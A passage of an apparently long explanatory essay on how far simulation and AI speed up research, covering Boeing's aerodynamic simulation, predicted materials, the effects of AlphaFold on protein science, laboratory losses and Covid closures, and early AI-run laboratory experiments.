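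The two methods also differ in where they are reliable. Near cruising speed, the disturbed air forms a thin layer along the wing, and even simplified equations work surprisingly well. With the flaps out for take-off or landing, the flow is more complicated, and many programs overestimated the wing's maximum lift. Engineers know the equations for both cases, but a computer cannot simulate every small eddy around a full-sized aircraft, so the programs rely on approximate models of turbulence. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan doubted that even unlimited computing power would solve all of CFD's problems.

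Much of the benefit Boeing got from computational fluid dynamics (CFD) was better aircraft, which a count of tests saved would miss. According to Tinoco, the company turned to CFD out of "desperation", because designers could not reach their drag targets by making and testing model wings. A 1% change in the lift-to-drag ratio makes a big difference to an airline's fuel bill.

### Total development time for aircraft

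The table shows how long Boeing took to bring four aircraft from launch, when it committed to building them, to their first airline service.

| Aircraft | Launch | First airline service | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 767 | 1978 | 1982 | About 4 years |
| 777 | 1990 | 1995 | Just under 5 years |
| 787 | 2004 | 2011 | 7½ years |
| 777X | 2013 | 2027 at the earliest | At least 13 years |

Boeing had planned to put the 787 into service in 2008, but it was late, mostly because of manufacturing and supplier problems that better airflow calculations could not fix. The 777X first flew in 2020, but its tests will continue into 2027, according to *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* (Dexter, 2026). *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* reports that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, attributed the latest delay to the engines, which still lacked certification.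 In *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (November 2026), Aviation Week expected another delay.

Simulation may still have saved time. The 787 used new materials, and American regulators became stricter after two crashes of the 737 MAX, so the later projects might have taken longer without simulation. But wing tests fell by at least three quarters, and the time it took to develop an aircraft did not visibly fall. The contrast with cars is partly due to scale, since a carmaker can build and destroy a prototype far more easily than an aircraft maker can.

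In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Duraisamy applies Amdahl's law to commercial aviation. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows the industry down. Even if AI made that part instantaneous, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.3)). The other 70% includes physical tests, certification, new production lines and the replacement of existing fleets. The history of the 787 and 777X makes an estimate much larger than 30% hard to defend.

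### From predicted crystals to useful materials

In materials science, the main calculation is used to predict whether a crystal would be stable. If some combination of other compounds with the same elements has lower energy, the crystal will tend to break down into them. Quantum mechanics governs these energies, but the exact equations are too hard to solve for most solids. Physicists therefore use *density functional theory*, an approximation based on how densely electrons occupy each point in space. The Materials Project, a free database that researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory launched in 2011, offers such calculations for well over 100,000 materials.

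Google DeepMind's GNoME system used this database to train neural networks, which are much faster than the original calculation. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant and colleagues, 2023) describes how the networks selected promising crystals from a very large set of candidates. The team checked the selected crystals with density functional theory and added the results to the training data. It found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials. About 381,000 still looked stable when also compared with each other, and other researchers had already made 736 of these independently.

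The 736 crystals that had been made are encouraging, but they do not give a success rate because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The team's main check showed that the networks could predict the results of density functional theory, which is itself a calculation. Predicting what will form in a furnace is harder. A crystal with low energy may still be useless, or impossible to make by any known recipe. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements.

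The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, was built to make predicted materials quickly. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that it produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

Other chemists soon disputed the last step. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the predictions neglected disorder. The calculations had placed each element at its own position in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share positions. Many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known disordered materials.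 Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The critics' argument about novelty seems strong. It doesn't dispute the robots' speed, since they did carry out the mixing and heating. The weak point was the test used to identify what they had made, and faster synthesis only made identification errors accumulate more quickly.

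Smaller projects have gone further, making and testing some of the materials they predicted. In 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that they had narrowed 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours of computing. They made and tested one family of these, and the whole project took almost nine months to reach a working prototype battery. In 2025, Microsoft presented MatterGen, a model that designs crystals with requested properties. One design, made by Microsoft's collaborators, had a resistance to compression within 20% of the target.

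| Project | Candidates | Made | Commercial use by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 381,000 predicted stable | 736, independently | None known |
| A-Lab | 58 targets | 41 by its own count, none of them new according to critics | None known |
| Microsoft and Pacific Northwest | 32 million screened, 18 shortlisted | One family | Prototype battery only |

The first column grew enormously while the last hardly changed, but it is too early to call the predictions a failure because materials often take a decade or more to reach the market. DeBardeleben expects that if machine reasoning becomes abundant, new measurements and well-kept older data will become more valuable as simulation expands, because they show where researchers can trust simulation results.

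### The withdrawn study of a materials company

For several months, one paper appeared to show that AI had already overcome these limits. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described an experiment with 1,018 scientists at a large American company. It claimed that those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

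People cited the paper as the first causal evidence that AI speeds up industrial research, and as a sign that later stages did not cancel the gain. They also cited its claim that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little.

The paper's results are not evidence for any of this, even as rough estimates. In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper's results also do not support Tranchero's finding about drug companies, which the paper claimed to confirm for individual scientists.

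### The conditions for replacing a test

Simulation works best when researchers know the governing equations and can solve them accurately enough. Both are largely true for crashes and for wings at cruise. For a wing at take-off, researchers know the equations but cannot solve them accurately enough, and nobody has usable equations for a patient with Alzheimer's disease.

Enough good data can sometimes make up for missing or unsolvable equations. AlphaFold, for example, learned to predict protein structures by training on a large collection of measured ones. Duraisamy gives short-term weather forecasting as another success for AI, but points out that it depended on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on combining them with sensor data.

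Checking the result must also be practical. A crash takes a fraction of a second and the company can measure the damage the same day, so BMW could compare its models with real crashes repeatedly over two decades. A drug developer might wait years for one trial result, and a single result is weak evidence of whether the model will be right about the next drug.

Simulations also compare designs more reliably when the new design is close to an old one, because the errors tend to cancel. Suppose two similar wings have true drags of 250 and 245 units, and a program gives 262 and 257. Both figures are 12 too high, but the difference of 5 is correct, so the program still identifies the better wing. Tinoco shows cases in which two programs gave different figures for total drag but agreed on the difference between designs. If the new wing causes a different kind of airflow, the two errors may no longer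 match. The same problem could affect AI models that propose crystals or molecules unlike anything in their training data.

A simulation that compares designs correctly is enough to choose one, but may not be enough to get it approved. Safety law sets fixed limits, so the regulator needs to know that the predicted figure is accurate. BMW says its early simulations were rough and could only compare designs, but later ones gave reliable absolute figures. In aviation, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan report early efforts to certify small design changes by calculation, which avoids some expensive and dangerous test flights.

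They also point out that a regulator will want results it can trace and repeat. Wind tunnels have changed little for decades, so engineers know how to use their measurements to predict how an aircraft will perform in flight. CFD programs change from year to year, and each new version has a shorter record than the one it replaces. Rapid improvement can therefore delay regulators' acceptance of CFD even as it makes the predictions more accurate.

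## AlphaFold: what free protein structure predictions did to research

Calculation took decades to replace some wind tunnel testing, but a similar change in biology happened almost at once. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, along with hundreds of thousands of predictions that anyone could download. Economists have since studied what researchers did after an expensive task became almost free.

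### An expensive task becomes free

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape helps explain what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding the order of the amino acids is cheap because it follows from the DNA, but measuring the shape is expensive. Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that measuring one structure costs about $100,000 or more and takes months to years. In half a century, researchers had published about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

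AlphaFold gets much of its information from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, they tend to change together across related species. A neural network combines these patterns with what it has learned from measured structures to predict where each part of the chain lies. It also gives every amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

A regular competition has tested programs that predict protein structures since 1994, using structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. Its assessors treat a prediction that scores 90 as equal to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about 1,500 times as many as laboratories had characterised in all previous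 decades, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*.

AlphaFold is probably the cleanest test so far of how AI affects a science. The improvement in predictions surprised the field, so few researchers could have planned for it, and it is unusually clear which task the software took over. But everyone received the predictions on the same day, so there is no group of scientists without them to use as a comparison. Hill and Stein therefore compare proteins instead of people. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures laboratories had already measured, but for the others they were often the first structural information anyone had.

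### Laboratories kept running experiments

Laboratories did not deposit new protein structures at a lower rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, and the rate may have risen slightly. Hill and Stein measured this in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before they can publish it. They counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and the COVID-19 virus. More than 60% of the structures from the end of the period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. The leading journals also kept publishing these structures at the same rate.

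Structural biologists may keep measuring protein structures partly out of habit, since they have spent years learning how. But the predictions can also be wrong or incomplete. Hill and Stein cite a comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues of about 100 predicted and measured structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know its shape when it is bound to a drug or embedded in a cell membrane.

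Laboratories have instead made AlphaFold part of the experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common way to measure a protein's structure, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the structure from how the rays scatter. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, fewer than half of the proteins with no measured relative were solved this way. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions made up more than half of the starting structures that researchers named for proteins without a close measured relative.

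AlphaFold made the last of the three steps easier, but researchers still needed a crystal and an X-ray source. This fits the weak-link models, in which a faster calculation adds little when physical work limits output. The evidence is not strong, because the number of structures also depends on how many laboratories have funding, which AlphaFold did not change.

### More research on little-known proteins

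Most biologists use protein structures to study something else and do not measure the structures themselves. Hill and Stein give the example of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who wanted to know how sperm and egg cells recognise each other in zebrafish. Her laboratory had found the necessary protein on the egg but not its partner on the sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to reproduction, helped the team propose that it joins two other sperm proteins to form the partner. The team then confirmed this with experiments.

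To see how common such cases are, Hill and Stein used a database in which trained biologists link papers to the proteins they are about. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and left out papers that only report a structure. About 8% of the proteins had a measured structure before AlphaFold. After the release, research on the rest rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on that 8%, depending on how one counts a paper about several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase was 35 to 40%. Papers on how proteins relate to disease were among those that shifted most toward proteins without a measured structure, though not until about 2023.

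Two checks suggest that AlphaFold was the cause. By 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. DeepMind also published no predictions for chains of fewer than 15 amino acids, and Hill and Stein found that research grew much faster on proteins just above that limit than on those just below it. The second estimate is too imprecise to show how much faster, with a plausible range for 2024 of 2 to 200 times.

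The 16% increase for unsolved proteins is relative to solved ones. The database lists 29% fewer papers a year per unsolved protein after the release than before, and 39% fewer per solved protein, and dividing 0.71 by 0.61 gives 1.16. Much of the fall is probably due to the time that the biologists who maintain the database take to add recent papers. The comparison is still valid if this delay removes the same percentage of papers from both groups.

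Even if the 40% figure is right, it is a small response to a 1,500-fold increase in available structures. Biologists need many things besides a predicted shape to study a protein, and those cost as much as before.

### Early drug research

The public database ChEMBL contains more than 24 million results from tests of how strongly a molecule binds to a possible target. Hill and Stein made the same comparison with these data and found no significant shift towards the newly predicted proteins.

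Their best estimate is a relative increase of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −22% to about +34%. Drug research on these proteins could therefore have grown as much as basic research did without the study detecting it. The result rules out the boom some observers had predicted, but not a moderate gain.

If there really was little change, Hill and Stein think the more likely reason is that a structure is not enough to start a drug project. Someone must first show what the protein does and that it plays a part in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. The growth in papers on disease suggests that this work has begun. Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for medicine. They cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%.

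By contrast, drug companies responded quickly to the genetic associations that Tranchero studied. An association suggests that a gene matters in some disease, whereas a predicted structure gives no such reason to choose one protein over another.

### Which structures laboratories measured

The purpose of experiments can change even when their number stays steady. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) tested whether the number of experiments grew faster for proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicted with more confidence. They studied 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and compared them by coverage, the share of a protein's amino acids with a confidence score of at least 70.

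After the release, laboratories deposited 41% more structures of a fully covered protein than of one with no coverage, relative to the pattern before it. For proteins that had a measured structure before 2017, the increase was 64%. These figures compare full coverage with none, but few proteins have coverage near zero. Between the top and bottom quarters of proteins ranked by coverage, the differences are 14% and 21%, respectively.

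Laboratories did not produce more first structures after AlphaFold. The chance that a laboratory would measure the structure of a fully covered protein for the first time fell by about 31%, though Mohnen and Gans acknowledge that part of this decline started before AlphaFold. The first structures they did produce were more often of proteins similar to ones already in the archive.

The table shows how the content of the new structures changed for a fully covered protein compared with an uncovered one.

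| What the new structure shows | Change |
|---|---|
| A fold (overall shape) not seen in any earlier structure | −62% |
| The first member of a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| A protein together with a biologically relevant molecule, such as a drug | +22% |
| A new shape of a protein already in the archive | +41% |
| Confirmation of a known structure, with nothing new | +176% |

Mohnen and Gans explain the pattern with two opposing effects. A prediction reduces the need for experiments that would have revealed the same basic shape, but it makes experiments that build on that shape more useful, such as those studying how the protein moves or binds a drug. The last row is harder to interpret, because laboratories may be checking important predictions or depositing easy results that add little.

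These estimates depend on statistical adjustments more than Hill and Stein's simple count does. In the raw data, deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to improvements in cryo-electron microscopy, which takes pictures of frozen proteins and works well on large ones whose structures AlphaFold has difficulty predicting. They adjust for a protein's size, how much it had been studied before and several other traits. If the adjustment misses part of the microscopes' effect, the 41% estimate will be wrong.

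According to Hill and Stein's summary, Jiarui Qian of the University of Virginia (2026) found instead that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well, especially those that interest few other researchers. She compared proteins within narrow classes and counted a protein as very well predicted if its average confidence was above 90. Mohnen and Gans add that the decline she found was in X-ray work. In their own results, structures from cryo-electron microscopy rose by a statistically significant 68%, while the estimated 34% rise in X-ray structures was not significant. Both results could be right, because a near-perfect prediction may make a routine X-ray structure pointless, while a good one helps a microscopist interpret a blurred image.

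### The scientists who used AlphaFold

A third approach is to follow the people who adopted the tool. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, compared researchers who cited AlphaFold with others in structural biology, using 5 million papers, patents and other records. The Innovation Growth Lab, where they work, did the study on commission.

Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures. Their total output of papers rose far less, by 2.5% for individuals and 5.1% for whole laboratories, and the laboratory increase is only marginally significant. Patents were about 23 to 34% more likely to cite their work. Papers linked to AlphaFold were also about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers' work as a whole showed no such gain.

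These are associations, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say that they cannot rule out other causes. Ambitious, well-funded laboratories may both adopt new tools early and produce more. In their comparison, scientists who adopted other recent methods had similar gains in papers and patent citations, so some of the advantage may be common to early adopters in general. Citations in patents and clinical articles also do not show that the research led to a treatment.

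Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, asked which universities benefited. They ranked 500 by their earlier success in 17 top journals and divided them into four groups, each with a quarter of the papers. The lowest group, of 364 universities, increased its share of structural biology papers in these journals from about 24% to 30% by 2023, at the expense of the leading universities. There was no similar shift in papers on other subjects.

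The result resembles the gains of middle-ranked universities from BITNET, but most of the rise came in the two years after the first AlphaFold in 2018. That version was not accurate enough to replace experiments and came without a database of predictions, so it seems unlikely to have changed so many papers so quickly. The evidence is more convincing in protein research outside structural biology, where the lowest group's share started to rise only after AlphaFold 2, from 26% to 30%. Both measures are shares of limited journal space, so they cannot show that science as a whole produced more.

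### How the total can stay flat

Hill and Stein found no change in the number of structures, while Mohnen and Gans report a 41% increase and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report an increase of 45% or more. These results can all be correct because they measure different quantities.

As with the gold maps, a relative gain can come from moving effort from one group to the other. Laboratories might measure 100 structures a year, half of them of well-predicted proteins. If they then switched eight or nine projects from the other proteins to the well-predicted ones, the ratio between the groups would rise by about 40%, but the total would stay at 100. Mohnen and Gans use difference-in-differences, which compares the two groups, so their estimate doesn't measure changes in the total.

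The measured growth in basic research could also have come from a shift between proteins, with no additional research. Hill and Stein's averages imply about 110,000 papers on solved proteins and 85,000 on unsolved ones between 2017 and 2020, with each paper divided among the proteins it covers. If biologists had switched about 10,000 of these papers, or one in twenty, from solved to unsolved proteins, research on the unsolved group would have risen by 22% relative to the solved group, which matches the measured effect.

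Another explanation for the gap between users and the whole field is that users account for a small share of the structures deposited. According to Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with a paper that cites AlphaFold. If AlphaFold had raised those laboratories' output by 45%, the total would be only about 7% higher than without it. An increase that small would be hard to see in quarterly counts that vary anyway.

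A flat total therefore rules out a large effect of AlphaFold on the pace of structural biology, at least as measured by the number of structures, but not a smaller one. AlphaFold more clearly affected what researchers chose to study.

### Did research spread to new proteins?

The studies mostly agree that biologists who use structures in other work turned more attention to genes whose protein had no measured structure. Sun and colleagues examined 248,191 papers that use structures this way and found that a growing share dealt with such genes. By 2025 the share was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend, a relative increase of 22%. Their data were different from Hill and Stein's, as was their comparison group (papers that mention genes but don't use structures), so the agreement is good evidence that attention spread.

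The studies conflict on how AlphaFold affected the laboratories that measure protein structures. Sun and colleagues found that the share of each project's structures from unfamiliar protein families had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, and stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. The change was concentrated among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also associate the tool with more unusual structures. But Mohnen and Gans find that high prediction confidence is associated with fewer first structures and fewer new families.

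Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Mohnen and Gans included only proteins that were in a curated catalogue before 2017, while Sun and colleagues used the whole archive, which also contains newly discovered proteins. Sun and colleagues assume that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line without AlphaFold, but it might have levelled off. They also find 38% more novel proteins in papers that cite AlphaFold, but this may be because people who study an unfamiliar protein have the most reason to look up its prediction. Mohnen and Gans found that some of the fall in first structures came before AlphaFold. Even the direction of the effect on first structures will remain uncertain until someone applies both measures to the same set of proteins.

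### Training data for later models

The choice of experiments also affects future AI models, which will be trained on the resulting measurements. If a tool leads scientists to work in areas where its predictions are already good, there will be little data from other areas to train later models. Mohnen and Gans point out that a laboratory has no reason to take this into account, because it gets credit for its own discovery but not for the value of an unusual structure to whoever trains the next model.

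The results are mixed on whether this is happening. The archive is gaining more of the data that newer models need, such as proteins in different shapes and proteins attached to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. But the archive is gaining fewer new families and folds from the proteins that AlphaFold 2 covers well.

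The shortage of alternative shapes has already caused errors. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, and *Fold-switching Proteins* (2025) reports that AlphaFold-based methods do not reliably predict the switch. It attributes one such method's occasional successes to memorised structures. More measurements of the same protein in different states could help, so the shift that Mohnen and Gans describe may improve later models in this respect but limit them in another.

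The loss of new folds may also matter less than it seems. Hill and Stein note that AlphaFold 2 does nearly as well without any similar structure to copy, because it relies on evolutionary patterns. Proteins with few known relatives lack those patterns, so their measured structures are harder to replace. Nobody has yet shown that a later model performs worse because of what laboratories chose to measure.

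Reversing the trend would be expensive. Between 2000 and 2017, the American Protein Structure Initiative chose proteins from families with no known structure. Mohnen and Gans report that fewer than 3% of the proteins selected in such efforts reached the archive, and that each structure cost roughly $66,000 to $138,000. Most failures happen while researchers are producing, purifying and crystallising the protein, before a prediction can help to interpret the data.

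### AI and the range of science

Hao and colleagues looked for a similar narrowing in the scientific literature across many fields. They found that researchers who used AI published more papers than those who did not, but as a group covered a smaller range of topics. As with the Innovation Growth Lab's figures, AI may not have caused the higher output, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it. The narrower range is harder to explain that way, though it could arise because AI is usable only in some areas.

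The contrast with the spread of basic research after AlphaFold may come from where each tool helps most. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing a project's chance of success with and without the tool. Suppose a tool raises that chance from 50% to 60% on a familiar problem and from 5% to 15% on an obscure one. The obscure project is still riskier, but its chance of success has tripled while the familiar one's has risen by only a fifth, so some scientists will switch to it. A tool that works only where data are plentiful has the opposite effect, and many AI tools are like this. AlphaFold, however, came with a prediction for nearly every known protein, including those that nobody had studied.

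### Limits of the evidence

The studies cover three or four years after the release, which is a short time in biology and a very short time in medicine. Hill and Stein describe saquinavir, the first approved drug to block HIV protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce. Researchers published the protease's structure in 1989, and the FDA approved the drug in 1995. This took six years instead of the usual 10 to 15 because regulators hurried. A drug against a protein whose structure first became known in 2021 would normally arrive in the 2030s.

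ChEMBL's public data could also miss a rise in drug companies' interest in proteins with newly predicted structures, because companies test molecules in private and often never publish the results. Patents reveal some of this work, but only after a delay.

All of this evidence comes from one field, which was unusually well prepared. Structural biologists had shared their results in a single archive for fifty years and had an agreed score for judging predictions, and few sciences have either. The studies also concern AlphaFold 2, which mostly predicts the structures of single proteins. They cannot show the effects of newer models that predict how a drug binds, because those models take over a later step in drug design.

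## Laboratory capacity and hands-on skill

AlphaFold gave biologists free predictions, but they still had to supply the crystals, cells and animals. Wars, fires and a pandemic have instead taken away laboratories, or the people who worked in them, while leaving published knowledge in place. How far research output then fell, and for how long, is evidence of how much laboratories and their staff contribute.

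### Bombed buildings and dismissed scientists

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings at German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists. Some departments lost a large share of their staff and others lost nobody, depending on who worked there. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some university buildings and missed others. Neither loss had much to do with how well a department's research was going, so each works as a natural experiment.

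A department's output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run when it lost 10% of its scientists, four times the drop of 0.05 when it lost 10% of its physical capital. Output later recovered from the loss of capital but stayed lower in the long run after the loss of scientists.

Much research now depends on instruments that cost far more than anything a chemistry department owned in 1940, so bombing a laboratory might do more lasting harm today. The comparison also doesn't show what the dismissed scientists had contributed. They had ideas, trained students, attracted other good scientists and knew how to make experiments work. AI might replace some of these contributions much more easily than others.

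### Laboratory disasters

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied laboratory losses, some of which a university could not replace by buying new equipment. In January 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university put the cost at $4 million, but one of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

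Baruffaldi and Gaessler collected about a hundred such events in Europe and North America, including accidents, crimes and natural disasters, and excluded any with human casualties. They matched each affected laboratory head with a similar scientist at a comparable institution, for a total of 488 people, and compared how the two groups' publications changed.

The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers, or 18% fewer when weighted by impact. The average laboratory head showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later. The number of papers in the top 5% by quality fell about twice as much as the number in the bottom half. Output barely changed for colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories were undamaged, or for scientists who lost less than $100,000 worth of equipment and material. The decline therefore seems to come from the physical loss rather than from general disruption.

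What the scientists lost made a large difference. *Generic* capital is anything a laboratory can buy, and losing it reduced output for two years at most. *Specialised* capital is what scientists make for their own research, such as home-built instruments, animal strains and collected specimens. Losing that caused the lasting decline. In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's model, it builds up according to

growth of specialised capital = i × G

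where i is the share of a scientist's time that goes into building it and G is the stock of generic equipment. If AI took over everything else a scientist does, i could rise, but never above 1. Someone who used to spend a quarter of the week on a collection could then build it at most four times as fast. Even that is optimistic for living material, because breeding a mouse strain takes a certain number of generations however many hours anyone puts in.

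Specialised capital can also hold scientists back by making it harder to change topic. After losing it, scientists in older laboratories changed direction more than others and did recover. Those in very old laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment even became more productive, presumably because the replacements were better. But older laboratories also tend to have more senior heads with more contacts, so the laboratory's age may not fully explain these results.

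These results can be reconciled with Waldinger's because he followed departments. A department can recover from a fire by hiring someone who works on something else, but a scientist whose strains burned does not have that option. Both studies suggest that bought equipment is the easiest part of a laboratory to replace, and that people and the things they have made themselves are much harder to replace.

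Neither study suggests that research stops without its physical inputs. A 16% fall is far from a complete halt, but most laboratories lost only some of these inputs, and laboratory heads could still write up old results or work with others.

### The Covid-19 closures

In the spring of 2020, universities closed most of their laboratories within a few weeks, while journals, databases and home computers kept working. This was nearly the reverse of an AI information shock, which would increase information while laboratory capacity stayed the same. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, surveyed 4,535 lead researchers in the United States and Europe that April. Research time had fallen by 24% on average, with declines of 30 to 40% in fields such as biochemistry and chemistry and the smallest declines in fields such as mathematics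 and economics. The decline in some fields was four times that in others.

Closed laboratories were only part of the reason for the lost research time. Having a child under five was associated with a further loss of about 16%, more than any other personal characteristic. Whether a scientist's own facility had closed did not help predict the loss, but this is weak evidence against the importance of laboratories because 91% of respondents worked at institutions that had closed to non-essential staff, which left few people to compare them with.

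In the survey *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life scientists*, only 10% of bench scientists said they were at least 80% as productive as usual, compared with 29% of computational scientists. The gap is in the expected direction, but most computational scientists also reported being below the 80% level.

By January 2021 working hours had almost recovered. In *Loss of New Ideas*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) surveyed 6,982 lead researchers and found that scientists who did not work on Covid-19 published 9% less in 2020 than in 2019 but started 36% fewer new projects, or about one fewer each. The early survey could not have shown this drop in new projects.

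This time the decline was nearly the same in every field. If closed laboratories had been the main cause, mathematicians should have started almost as many projects as usual. Gao and colleagues suspect causes that all fields shared, such as stress and the lack of in-person meetings, and new collaborations on subjects other than Covid-19 did fall by about 5%. Their evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that something other than equipment or published information helps scientists start new work.

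The pandemic also moved research effort between subjects. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, applied difference-in-differences to 3.6 million papers and found that output on topics related to Covid-19 rose 6.5-fold, while output on unrelated topics fell by 10 to 12%. Some of the loss in other fields therefore probably came from scientists changing subject. Laboratories can evidently switch to a new problem quickly when the reason is strong enough, but they do less other work as a result.

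### What AI-directed laboratories have achieved

If laboratory work is scarce, the obvious remedy is to automate it. In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The A-Lab, whose discoveries other chemists dispute, was an early example. Newer projects often use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose the experiments.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one of the largest experiments in AI-designed, automated lab work in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds. The best mixture cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. The test was unusually good because the protein glows, which let the robots measure the yield directly. The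 result covers only one protein and one production system, and people still handled the reagents and helped improve the procedures.

A group led by Milad Abolhassani at North Carolina State University sped up data collection instead. Most automated chemistry systems mix the ingredients, wait for the reaction to finish and then measure the product. In 2025 the group described a system that keeps changing the mixture as it flows through a narrow channel and measures it continuously. It collects at least ten times as much data as the older approach, although each reaction takes just as long.

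In protein design, ideas now far outnumber laboratory tests. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model produced 318,000 designs in 64 hours. The laboratory tested a selection of 211, about one in every 1,500, and 17 of those (8%) met the target for binding.

Lab robots have mostly suited repetitive work because someone had to write a program for each new procedure. That programming is information work, and AI can now do some of it. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robots and instruments on a real bench. In one run, it also prepared the reference images for its own display-reading software. The researchers still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each run had met its criteria. If such systems become reliable, automation will be worthwhile for much shorter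 series of experiments.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Over three rounds, Google's Gemini proposed short strands of DNA that might bind to certain human proteins, analysed the results and diagnosed failures. A commercial supplier made the DNA and screened the orders for safety, and the researchers checked the laboratory tests. A loop like this takes at least as long as the supplier needs to fill an order, however fast the model reasons.

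A robot also needs the right experiment to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. The agents saw only the records that existed at the time of each decision and were asked what to do next. The researchers graded each answer on 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

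The agents usually interpreted past experiments well. They often had the knowledge to choose the next one too, since a one-sentence hint was enough to bring it out. But they lacked a sense of which facts mattered. The score may be somewhat harsh, because an agent with a better idea than the laboratory's would lose marks. Each agent also made only one attempt per task.

### More experiments or shorter projects

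Most of these results are gains in throughput. Whether they also shorten a project depends on how its experiments relate to each other. In this invented example, every round takes three weeks because cells have to grow. A person can run 20 tests per round, and a robot can run 2,000.

| Project | By hand | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1,000 separate mixtures | 50 rounds, 150 weeks | 1 round, 3 weeks |
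| Run five experiments, each based on the last result | 5 rounds, 15 weeks | 5 rounds, 15 weeks |

The robot saves almost three years on the first project and nothing on the second. Hebenstreit and colleagues based their 25-fold factor for physical tasks on cases more like the first. A laboratory can sometimes turn a project of the second kind into one of the first kind by preparing for every likely result in advance, which uses more material but saves time. This is practical more often when 2,000 tests are available.

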